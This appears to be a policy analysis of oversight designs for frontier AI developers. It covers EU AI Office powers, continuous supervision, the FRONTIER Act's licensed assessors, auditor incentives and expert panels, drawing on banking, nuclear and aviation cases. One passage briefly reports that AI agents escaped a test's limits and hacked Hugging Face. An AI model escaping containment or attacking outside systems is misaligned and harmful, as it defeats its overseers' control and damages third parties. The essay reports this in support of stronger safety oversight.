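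- It can demand a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance.
- It can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The developer may have to give access through its programming interface or to source code.
- It can ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
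- It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act uses the word "request" for many of these measures, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

The EU also comes closest to requiring something like a safety case. Developers that have signed the Code of Practice must send the AI Office a report on each new model that poses systemic risk. It must justify the decision to proceed, explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the developer can release the model without the office's agreement. If the office finds a fatal flaw in the argument, the model may already be on sale across Europe, and withdrawing it will be much harder than delaying its release would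 have been.

Staffing is a further worry. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but this figure includes lawyers, economists and people who work on promoting AI, so fewer than that could scrutinize a technical argument about a frontier model. The office can bring in contractors, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the office will use its new powers.

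### Continuous supervision

In all three places, reviewers mostly see a model when it is nearly finished or already public. Government staff could instead follow the developer all year round. Wills argues for this approach, which comes from banking, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

Under the scheme, the law would prohibit a developer from certain activities, such as training a model above a certain amount of computing power, unless it submitted to supervision. The developer would then send regular reports on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, read internal documents, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings without opening a formal investigation.

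Government reviewers would also have discretion over how to respond. Wills expects them to start by giving informal guidance and spreading good safety practices among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

A supervisor who learned of the novice trial while the developer was planning it could ask for more participants before it began. But as with ONR's inspectors, early contact can harm independence, and a supervisor who helped design a trial may be slow to criticise it.

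Supervisors could also see what happens before release. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. A review that began only when a developer wanted to launch a product would have come too late for this incident. The chair of the House of Commons science committee later asked ministers in a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

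Resident examiners are the most intensive form of supervision. The Federal Reserve assigns standing teams to the largest American banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two inspectors at each nuclear power site, where they can walk around the plant and attend meetings. An examiner at an AI company could watch an evaluation run and read the discussion of an awkward result, instead of relying on the account in the safety case. The examiner would have to take fewer facts on trust than nuclear and offshore assessors do.

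### Two designs for mandatory vetting

In Third Way's proposal, Sexton wants an independent evaluation of every new frontier model before launch to determine whether it is safe to release. A model that failed could not go on sale. Decisions to block a model would be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. Companies that defend critical infrastructure could get access before the general public.

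Sexton leaves open whether CAISI should do the vetting itself or the government should license private assessors. Government vetting has clear lines of responsibility and easier access to classified information, which may matter a good deal for weapons risks. Sexton criticizes the two current congressional bills because neither requires anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether to block a model. This criticism seems right, and it applies to the EU as well.

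ARI's design starts with the developer's safety framework instead of the individual model. The government would set minimum standards covering five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Federal teams would test models against those standards, and a separate team, like those at the Federal Reserve, would examine the developer's practices. ARI wants both because tests might show that a model had crossed a danger threshold without the company responding, and an examination might show that the company had never run the tests it promised.

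The staff would review both compliance and adequacy. Private assessors might eventually do some of the compliance reviews, but the government would never delegate the adequacy reviews. If the developer and the government disagreed about a safeguard's adequacy, further development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. This would give the staff much more power than the British institute has, but it would also let an examiner with a poor objection hold up development or deployment.

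ARI's rules would apply to developers that had trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. ARI concedes that computing power is an imperfect measure, because better algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less of it. A company could therefore build a frontier model below the threshold and escape review until the regulator changed it. The rules would cover internal deployment, and developers would report every quarter on how far they had automated their own research.

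Regulators could combine the two designs. ARI's examiners would learn how a company works, and Third Way's decision before launch would give them a set time when their objections would count. A launch decision alone encourages rushed checking at the end. Examining only the framework could miss a model whose risks the framework does not describe well.

ARI notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments to "pace the frontier". Developers' support makes legislation easier to pass, but it is also a reason to examine who would write the standards. ARI would have the regulator take developers' advice on the standards but make the final decision itself.

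### Would the examiners stay independent?

Government staff who spend years inside one company are at obvious risk of capture, where a regulator comes to favour the industry it oversees. In one case from nuclear regulation, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracking at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio in 2001 and drafted an order to shut it for inspection by the end of the year. The commission let it run until February 2002. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving a liner less than a centimetre thick to hold in the pressure. Resident inspectors at the site had not caught the corrosion. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the company expense.

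The usual remedy is to rotate staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can stay at one site, and ARI would rotate examination teams and restrict job moves between those teams and the companies they examine. Rotation has a drawback in AI, where examiners may need a year to understand a developer's systems, which will have changed by then.

It may also be aimed at the wrong cause. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in the industry. The difference had more to do with how much weight regulators gave to local economic conditions, and partly with their resources.

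If the same is true of AI, a government may go easy on developers because it wants the investment and the strategic advantage, even if every examiner is honest. Rotating staff would not prevent this. The American government has the most at stake in its developers' success, while Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Britain's institute is not based in either of the AI superpowers. British reviewers might therefore be more willing to object, though they have less power to enforce their objections.

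Conflicts of interest can still arise in Britain. The science committee's chair wrote to complain that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of ARIA, the government's advanced research agency. ARIA does not review safety cases, but the episode shows how small the pool of senior people is.

Examiners can also see a problem and fail to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they did identify. More access to the bank would not have helped much with the second failure. An AI examiner's objections probably need to carry consequences by a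 fixed date, because examiners with discretion can easily put off acting.

### Uncertain rules and overreach

Companies worry about discretion for the opposite reason. Wills accepts that supervision can leave a developer unsure how to comply, and that supervisors may make arbitrary decisions or obstruct useful products. The banks in the study by Agarwal and colleagues had good reason to complain, because their ratings depended partly on whose turn it was to inspect them. In 2025 American bank regulators stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", a vague category that critics said examiners had used to push banks into dropping lawful customers.

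In reply, ARI proposes publishing minimum standards and tying the government's powers to criteria in statute. Wills would limit supervision to the most capable systems and the most serious risks, but sees discretion as useful because fixed rules for AI go out of date quickly. A reasonable compromise might be to let examiners ask about anything, but require them to give a written reason, based on a published standard, before delaying a model.

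The evidence that supervision stifles business is weaker than one might expect. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more of the supervisors' time, with similar banks that were not among the largest in their own districts. The banks with more supervision had less risky loans and less volatile results, but they did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits. This is some of the best evidence for continuous supervision, but all of these banks already had supervisors, so it shows the effect of adding supervision rather than introducing it. A bank's growth is also only a rough guide to what might happen to AI research.

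The risk of political overreach is harder to dismiss. Sexton warns that a government with formal authority over releases could use it for reasons other than safety, and thinks private assessors might insulate decisions from the White House. But the Fable 5 episode happened without any law granting that authority. Since the government already intervenes, a law requiring it to give reasons and evidence might restrain it.

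### Protecting what the examiners know

A body that reviewed every frontier developer would be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold details of unreleased models, security weaknesses and perhaps methods for causing serious harm.

Bank supervisors have already had such a breach. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, disclosed that hackers had gained access to its emails, including sensitive information about banks' finances. The hackers had been reading some officials' messages for more than a year. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly responded by sending the agency less information electronically, so the breach also damaged supervision.

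Wills and ARI both call for strong security, which is sensible but too general to be much of an answer by itself. A more specific answer is to use resident examiners, who can read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, so the agency holds fewer secrets. However, the developer's systems would record what the examiners opened, and the developer might work out from this which objection was coming. Some evidence would also have to leave the premises for anyone else to check the examiners' judgement.

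### Pay and numbers

AI companies can pay far more than governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has still attracted top technical people while paying less than the private sector. Wills argues that governments can also offer public service and real decision-making authority. The institute has recruited without offering such authority, which is encouraging, but it may find it harder to keep people who see companies ignore their advice.

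Bank regulators deal with the problem partly by paying more. Congress lets the main federal ones set salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers. Charging developers for their own supervision, as ONR charges nuclear operators, would make higher pay easier to afford.

If each resident team had 15 people, and each person cost $500,000 a year including support and equipment, teams at five developers would cost $37.5 million a year. That is small by the industry's standards but two and a half times CAISI's present budget, and it excludes the cost of testing models. Sexton wants Congress to authorise at least $100 million a year, which would still be less than ONR's income.

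Even then, ARI expects a government to run short of capacity. It thinks the government can keep enough expertise to judge the hardest questions, but probably cannot examine every developer continuously as the number of models, risks and uses grows. ARI would allow private assessors in an area only after the government had certified that enough competent ones existed. Government staff would keep doing some examinations, partly so that they could still judge the private assessors' work.

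## Licensed outside assessors: selection, payment and access

ARI would let private assessors check whether a developer follows its own rules, but government staff would decide whether those rules are good enough. The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), would give both jobs to private organisations. It would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the bill.

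Private assessors appeal mainly because they add capacity. They can offer salaries closer to what developers pay, and they can grow without waiting for Congress to fund them. Some developers already let outside assessors in voluntarily, but Brundage and colleagues note that the contracts are usually bespoke and their terms rarely public. The bill would replace those terms with common rules, but the developer would still choose its assessor.

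### Which developers would need an IVO

The bill sorts developers into tiers. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as "large" if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It counts as "very large" if revenue exceeded $5 billion and development spending reached $10 billion.

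Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with it. Only very large developers would need an IVO, which would continually assess whether the framework, the company's governance, its monitoring and its safeguards are adequate. The assessment would cover the company's internal use of its models as well as the products it sells.

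Supporters quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argue, reasonably, that tying the duties to development spending spares smaller companies red tape. But a developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test, so a company that had spent $20 billion on development and sold nothing would not qualify. Such a company might also be the most likely to keep its best model for internal research.

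Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, even though those advances are a reason to lower the computing threshold.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

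A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

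The bill's test is weaker than the British duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. Suppose a model brings expected benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. Now suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the chance of catastrophe. A British operator would almost certainly have to adopt it, because it prevents $5 billion of expected harm a year. The bill's test doesn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could close some of this gap.

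The test also requires the assessor to estimate benefits. In the biology example, an IVO could agree that the novice trial was too small to rule out serious danger and still pass the model because it might speed up drug discovery. The developer would supply much of the evidence for that benefit and has reason to be optimistic. The people who might die in an attack may not be the ones who would gain from the drugs. Weighing the risk to one group against the benefit to the other is a political judgement, which the Commons committee wanted an accountable government to make. Under the bill, a private firm would make it first, using methods approved by the Under Secretary.

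### What an applicant must show

An applicant for a licence submits a plan setting out the benchmarks and methods it would use, how it would prescribe fixes and check that they work, and how it would keep its methods current as the technology changes. The plan also names the subcontractors and gives the technical qualifications of the people who would do the assessments.

The Under Secretary must then find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate to ensure acceptable risk mitigation in the models the applicant assesses. Read literally, the second requirement may be impossible to meet, because nobody has a method that ensures this for the most capable models. The Under Secretary would probably have to accept the best methods available, perhaps after consulting the expert panels the bill allows.

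The bill leaves the meaning of "independent" to regulations, due within 180 days of enactment. These must cover conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report their funding sources. For the annual compliance audit, the bill itself prohibits the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits the developer from tying payment to the result. It has no such prohibitions for IVOs, even though their judgements matter more. The regulations could add them, but putting them in the statute would be safer.

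The duty to retain an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take on a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 July 2027, the licensing rules would be due in December 2027. If the first such licence followed in April 2028, developers would have until April 2029 to retain an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until October 2029.

### Access and reports

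Once it has a client, the IVO can ask for unredacted documents, records, systems, interviews with staff, and anything else reasonably necessary. The developer must provide them promptly and can impose only security and confidentiality rules that are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The compliance auditor has more restricted access, since the developer may limit its note-taking and copying and make it read documents on the premises.

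If the developer materially limits what the IVO can see, the IVO must describe the limit in its report. A developer that breaks the access rules risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

The IVO reports at least every six months, and more often if it thinks the risks warrant it. Each report describes what the IVO examined, any failure or weakness it found and the corrective actions it recommends. The responsible partner signs a statement that the report is accurate and omits nothing material. The developer and the Under Secretary receive the report at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to soften a finding before the government sees it. The developer later publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

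If the IVO concludes that new information or a change to the model has invalidated an earlier finding, it must send a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including one to reproduce an IVO's findings.

This is deeper access than NOPSEMA's assessors have when they read an offshore safety case. But the developer only has to provide what the IVO requests, and an assessor cannot easily request a document it doesn't know exists.

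### Why an assessor gains by recording a flaw

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- Its plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It has departed from the plan badly enough to impair its work.
- A material change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its duties under the bill.
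- Models that it verified do not achieve acceptable risk mitigation.

The last ground has a defence. The IVO keeps its licence if it can show that it identified the flaw in a report and recommended an adequate fix, and that the problem persisted because the developer did not carry it out. This gives the assessor a reason to put the flaws it finds in writing.

Imagine two assessors reviewing the biology case. The first reports that a trial completed by only nine people cannot rule out that the model gives dangerous help, and recommends a larger trial, with stricter safeguards until the results arrive. The second has the same concern but omits it from its report to avoid an argument. The developer releases the model unchanged, and a government test later finds that it gives novices a great deal of help. The second assessor loses its licence for withholding its concern, while the first can cite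 its report in its defence.

Whether this is enough depends on how likely an assessor is to get caught if it stays silent about a serious flaw. Suppose a client is worth $10 million a year to an assessor that earns $30 million in total, and recording the flaw creates a 50% chance that the client leaves. Recording it then costs the assessor $5 million a year on average. Staying silent costs $30 million a year multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the flaw and the Under Secretary revokes the licence, so the assessor does better financially by staying silent if that chance is below about 17%. If the assessor has only the one client, the threshold rises to 50%. Very few companies would count as very large, so some IVOs might well depend on one or two of them.

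The defence may also encourage assessors to record every worry, because a report with 200 objections protects them better than one with five. The longer report is much less useful to the official who has to find the serious objections. The requirement to recommend an adequate fix limits this somewhat, because a vague warning would not qualify.

The licence matters more because the bill removes most of the threat of lawsuits. Nobody could sue an IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed while licensed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. Claimants would need clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the IVO, even if the IVO had lied.

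There is a case for some protection, since a small assessor could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe and might not find an insurer. Brundage and colleagues also favour protecting auditors who act in good faith, but only if they follow established best practice, and they want to avoid a gap in liability. The bill requires only that the assessor held a licence at the time.

### What happens after a bad report, and where the bill stands

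Under the July text, a developer could receive a damning report, tell the IVO within 14 days how it intends to respond, and keep selling the model. The bill penalises a developer that withholds access or fails to report, but doesn't list ignoring a recommended fix as a violation. The government can issue an emergency order only if the catastrophic risk is imminent, so a serious weakness that might lead to disaster in two years probably wouldn't qualify.

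On 1 December, Trahan (2026) announced in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that she was updating the bill. The new version would let the government order specific corrective actions, or pause a model, when a developer fails to mitigate catastrophic risk adequately. It would also give evaluators embedded access at the largest developers and require companies to report near misses. These changes would fix the July text's most serious weakness, but she has not said that they would change who selects the assessor.

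Congress has moved slowly. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's six sponsors, wanted a committee to consider amendments in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). But Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would not commit to a date and suggested that the vote might slip to the following year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). Eleven related AI bills cleared committee during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

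H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, so Trahan will almost certainly have to introduce the updated version as a new bill. Its prospects may be better then, because Democrats take control of both houses in January and plan to introduce many AI bills, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026).

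### Illinois and the other designs

Illinois will require annual audits from January 2028. These cover only compliance, so they are much closer to the federal bill's compliance audit than to its IVO assessment. They also apply to smaller companies. A developer with revenue of $600 million a year would need the Illinois audit but fall well below the IVO threshold.

The federal bill might displace the Illinois audits before they begin. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers concerning third-party audits, independent verification, transparency and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois law, SB 315, as one of the targets of this provision. For very large developers, replacing a compliance audit with an adequacy assessment would be an improvement if the IVO system worked. For developers that would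 not need an IVO, the federal compliance audit would be mostly similar to the Illinois audit it replaced.

According to Trahan, California will soon certify the independent evaluators who work directly with frontier developers.

It is less obvious what kind of organisation should do the work. Homewood and colleagues consider options including large accounting firms and specialist AI assessors. An accounting firm knows how to trace a claim to a record and manage conflicts of interest, but may not understand why a capability test is weak. A specialist AI assessor can judge the test but may lack those auditing skills, and is more likely to employ people who used to work for the developer or hope to. The two could work together, because the federal bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining fully responsible for the result.

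Google has proposed an industry-backed body under federal oversight. The closest existing model is probably the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. A single body would stop developers from choosing a lenient assessor. But the industry would still fund it, and even rival companies might agree that the standards should be easy to meet. Federal control over the standards and senior appointments would therefore matter more than who funds the body.

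Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an assessor checked, which readers can't learn from any of these arrangements. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can comment mainly on a particular system. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust and covers more of the organisation. At level four, the auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company.

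Level one is the best of current practice and the recommended baseline for frontier AI. The leading developers should reach level two soon, which would require more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of risks across the company. Levels three and four are not yet feasible. The FRONTIER bill's access rules look sufficient for level two. At that level, even a conscientious IVO probably could not rule out that a determined developer had deceived it.

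The bill's reports would benefit from a label like this, because without one a reader could easily mistake a review of documents for an investigation. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. The bill instead relies on the IVO to notice the change and send a supplemental report.

### Who picks and pays the assessor

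The central weakness is that the developer picks its own IVO and, because the bill provides no other funding, also pays it. An assessor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even without a bribe or explicit threat, because it knows which of its competitors are easier to work with.

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the assessor comes from factories in India. In the state of Gujarat, plants with high potential to pollute must submit an annual environmental audit, and each plant traditionally hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the state's pollution regulator. Of the 473 plants in the trial, 233 moved to a new audit system and 240 kept the old one.

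Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a friendly one. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of measuring pollution properly. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these repeat checks.

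Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, which is hard to explain as honest error.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, which suggests that incentives, rather than a few dishonest people, caused the false reports. Average pollution at plants under the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old one. The reduction came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment.

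This evidence is unusually strong, but it doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The reform would also be harder to copy for AI assessments. A second engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument, but two honest assessors might disagree about whether an AI safeguard is adequate, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that either was biased. Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from. If three IVOs held licences, random assignment would do little more than rotate the same three, and the developer would soon know all of them well.

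Even so, much of the package could carry over. The Under Secretary could assign an IVO to each developer for a few years, allowing objections only for a real conflict of interest. Developers could pay into a common fund, which would pay the assessors at set rates. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, though only to cover the cost of registration. A second assessor could repeat a random sample of the work on factual claims, such as whether a developer ran a test as described. The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments would allow this but not require it. In the earlier example, the assessor was tempted to stay silent because discovery was unlikely, and random repeat checks would make it more likely.

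Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, they would require auditors to disclose financial ties. They would also standardise the terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditors and developers.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies, though the companies still choose and pay those firms. Its inspectors found that auditors had signed off without enough evidence in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors pick some audits because they are riskier, so the average audit is probably better. But these rates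 come from a profession with settled standards and two decades of outside inspection, which a new AI assurance industry would lack.

It would be much easier to assign IVOs from the start than to take the choice away from developers later, because industries that benefit from an existing arrangement will resist changing it. Issuers of mortgage securities chose and paid the credit rating agencies that gave high ratings to many securities that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a public body would assign the agencies. The commission studied it but never adopted it.

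### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aircraft regulation shows how delegation can fail even when the law gives the regulator strong powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. These employees have a duty to the FAA, but the manufacturer pays their salaries and decides their promotions.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor had given it a false reading. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds late in development. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers told the transport department's inspector general that they had not known about it.

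In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. A House committee that investigated the crashes found that at least four of the FAA's representatives inside Boeing knew about the test, and it found no sign that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure.

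In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and it set penalties for managers who interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must check the assumptions behind a new or unusual critical feature before delegating work on that feature. Separately, the FAA had taken back from Boeing the issuing of the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, and it let Boeing resume some of that work in September 2025.

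In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not eliminated them.

An IVO would be a separate company, so its staff would be better protected than Boeing's representatives were. It would also report directly to the government. But under the FRONTIER bill, a developer could still strengthen a model or weaken a safeguard after the IVO had looked at it, much as Boeing changed MCAS late. The July text requires a supplemental report once the IVO has decided that a finding is out of date, but does not require the developer to tell the IVO about every change. Embedded access, as in Trahan's update, would make the IVO much less likely to miss one.

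The Boeing case also shows why the government needs its own experts. The FAA had delegated so much that some of its engineers did not know what to ask about. An Under Secretary with a small staff could end up in the same position, approving assessors' methods without being able to tell good ones from bad.

### Can a market supply good assessors?

Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, sees the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition, which government agencies rarely face, could produce better tests and faster reviews. However, developers are the customers, and they may prefer a quick, quiet assessor to a thorough one. Competition would probably improve quality only if the licence rules penalised poor work, or if someone other than the developer chose the assessor.

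The bill has gained support since its first draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that a safety group thought the earlier version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The sponsors then spent seven weeks narrowing the limits on state law and sharpening the audit rules. According to Capitol Releases, Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the draft, endorsed the revised bill. Capitol Releases also carried a statement from Nat Purser of AVERI, the auditing institute where Brundage works, who called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but wanted improvements to the text.

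OpenAI also backs the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A developer might welcome outside review because it expects to do well or prefers one federal rule to several state ones, so its support is weak evidence about whether the assessors would be tough enough.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late unless verification is truly independent and companies record their decisions as they make them. The point about records is a good one, because an assessor who arrives six months after a developer planned its novice trial needs to know why the developer chose the number of participants it did, and an explanation written for the assessor is less reliable than a memo from the planning meeting. The bill requires developers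 and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting material for five years, but this requirement doesn't oblige a developer to write the memo.

Sexton's more basic objection is that no IVO has to approve a model before release. Even an independent, expert and honest assessor might deliver its report months after the model is released. Trahan's proposed power to pause models would help, but the government would still have to act on the report after release.

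There may also be too few assessors for the threat of revocation to be credible. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron, its clients had to move to the remaining large firms, and regulators have worried ever since about losing another. If only two IVOs could assess the most capable models, an Under Secretary who revoked one licence would leave every developer dependent on the other. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report each year on the number of licensed IVOs, their capacity and their independence from the industry. The bill does not specify what the government should do if there are too few, though under the FRONTIER bill's timing rule, the duty to retain an IVO never begins if none is licensed.

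## Standing expert panels

A standing expert panel is a permanent committee of part-time outside experts that advises the deciding body. Its members usually have careers elsewhere, so they have less to lose by annoying the regulator or the developer. By contrast, government examiners may go easy on an industry that their government wants to succeed, and licensed assessors may go easy on the companies that hire them.

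The government or agency normally checks candidates' financial interests, then appoints members for fixed, renewable terms. Staff send the panel a case, often with their own assessment. The panel questions the people involved and then votes or writes an opinion, which rarely binds anyone. Panels differ in who chooses their cases, whether they meet in public and whether the agency has to respond to their advice.

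### The American reactor committee

The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) owes its legal position to a report that the government tried to keep private. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The commission voted three to one to issue a conditional construction permit anyway. It refused to show the report to Michigan's governor and offered it to Congress only in confidence.

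In 1957 Congress wrote the committee into law. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) explains that the committee must review every application for a commercial power reactor and that its reports must be public unless they contain classified information. The commission had objected that publishing the reports would make the experts less candid. Congressional staff thought it unreasonable to assume that experts would change their findings just because others could read them.

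The committee now has up to 15 members, whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appoints for four-year terms. They report to the NRC's commissioners rather than its staff. Members may work at most 130 days a year. The full committee meets about ten times a year, and its subcommittees more often.

The committee begins its main review once NRC staff have drafted their safety evaluation. It considers the reactor as a whole instead of repeating the work of the staff, who tend to divide a reactor by specialism and check each part against the rules. The committee questions the company about the design and the staff about why they found it acceptable.

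The committee does much of this work in public. Over four recent financial years, 55% of its meetings were fully open, 38% included a closed session to protect commercial secrets, and 7% were entirely closed. In September 2025, local people phoned in to a meeting to raise concerns about the owner's plan to restart the closed Palisades plant in Michigan. The committee found the plan sound, but advised NRC staff on cracking in the steam generator tubes and promised to monitor the plant's first months of operation.

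The committee sends its conclusions to the commissioners in a letter. Its advice is not binding, but if the letter recommends action, NRC staff explain in a published reply what they will change or why they think no change is needed. The commissioners settle any remaining disagreement.

### What the committee has changed

One of the clearest cases is the Piqua plant, which used a novel organic coolant. In 1959 the committee wrote that it could not consider the project to be "without undue public hazard" unless the site had a more substantial containment system. The applicant accepted the recommendation.

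More recently, the committee discussed NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, at 40 meetings between 2016 and 2020 and wrote 27 reports. It concluded in 2020 that NuScale's reactor design could operate without undue risk, but also listed several potentially significant problems and asked to look at them again. One was that cooling water could lose too much of its boron, which absorbs neutrons, and let the chain reaction restart. In 2022 NuScale applied for approval of a more powerful version with design changes that addressed these problems, and the committee recommended approval. A reviewer hired only for the original review might never have seen the changes.

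Interventions like this are uncommon. Since 2000 the NRC has issued six early site permits, which approve a location for a future reactor. The committee recommended action on only one, asking staff to be more explicit about the danger from explosions on passing Mississippi River traffic. The NRC has adopted or plans to adopt about 85% of the committee's 2023 recommendations in full, and the rest in part. That could mean the advice was good, or that the committee mostly asked for things the staff were willing to do.

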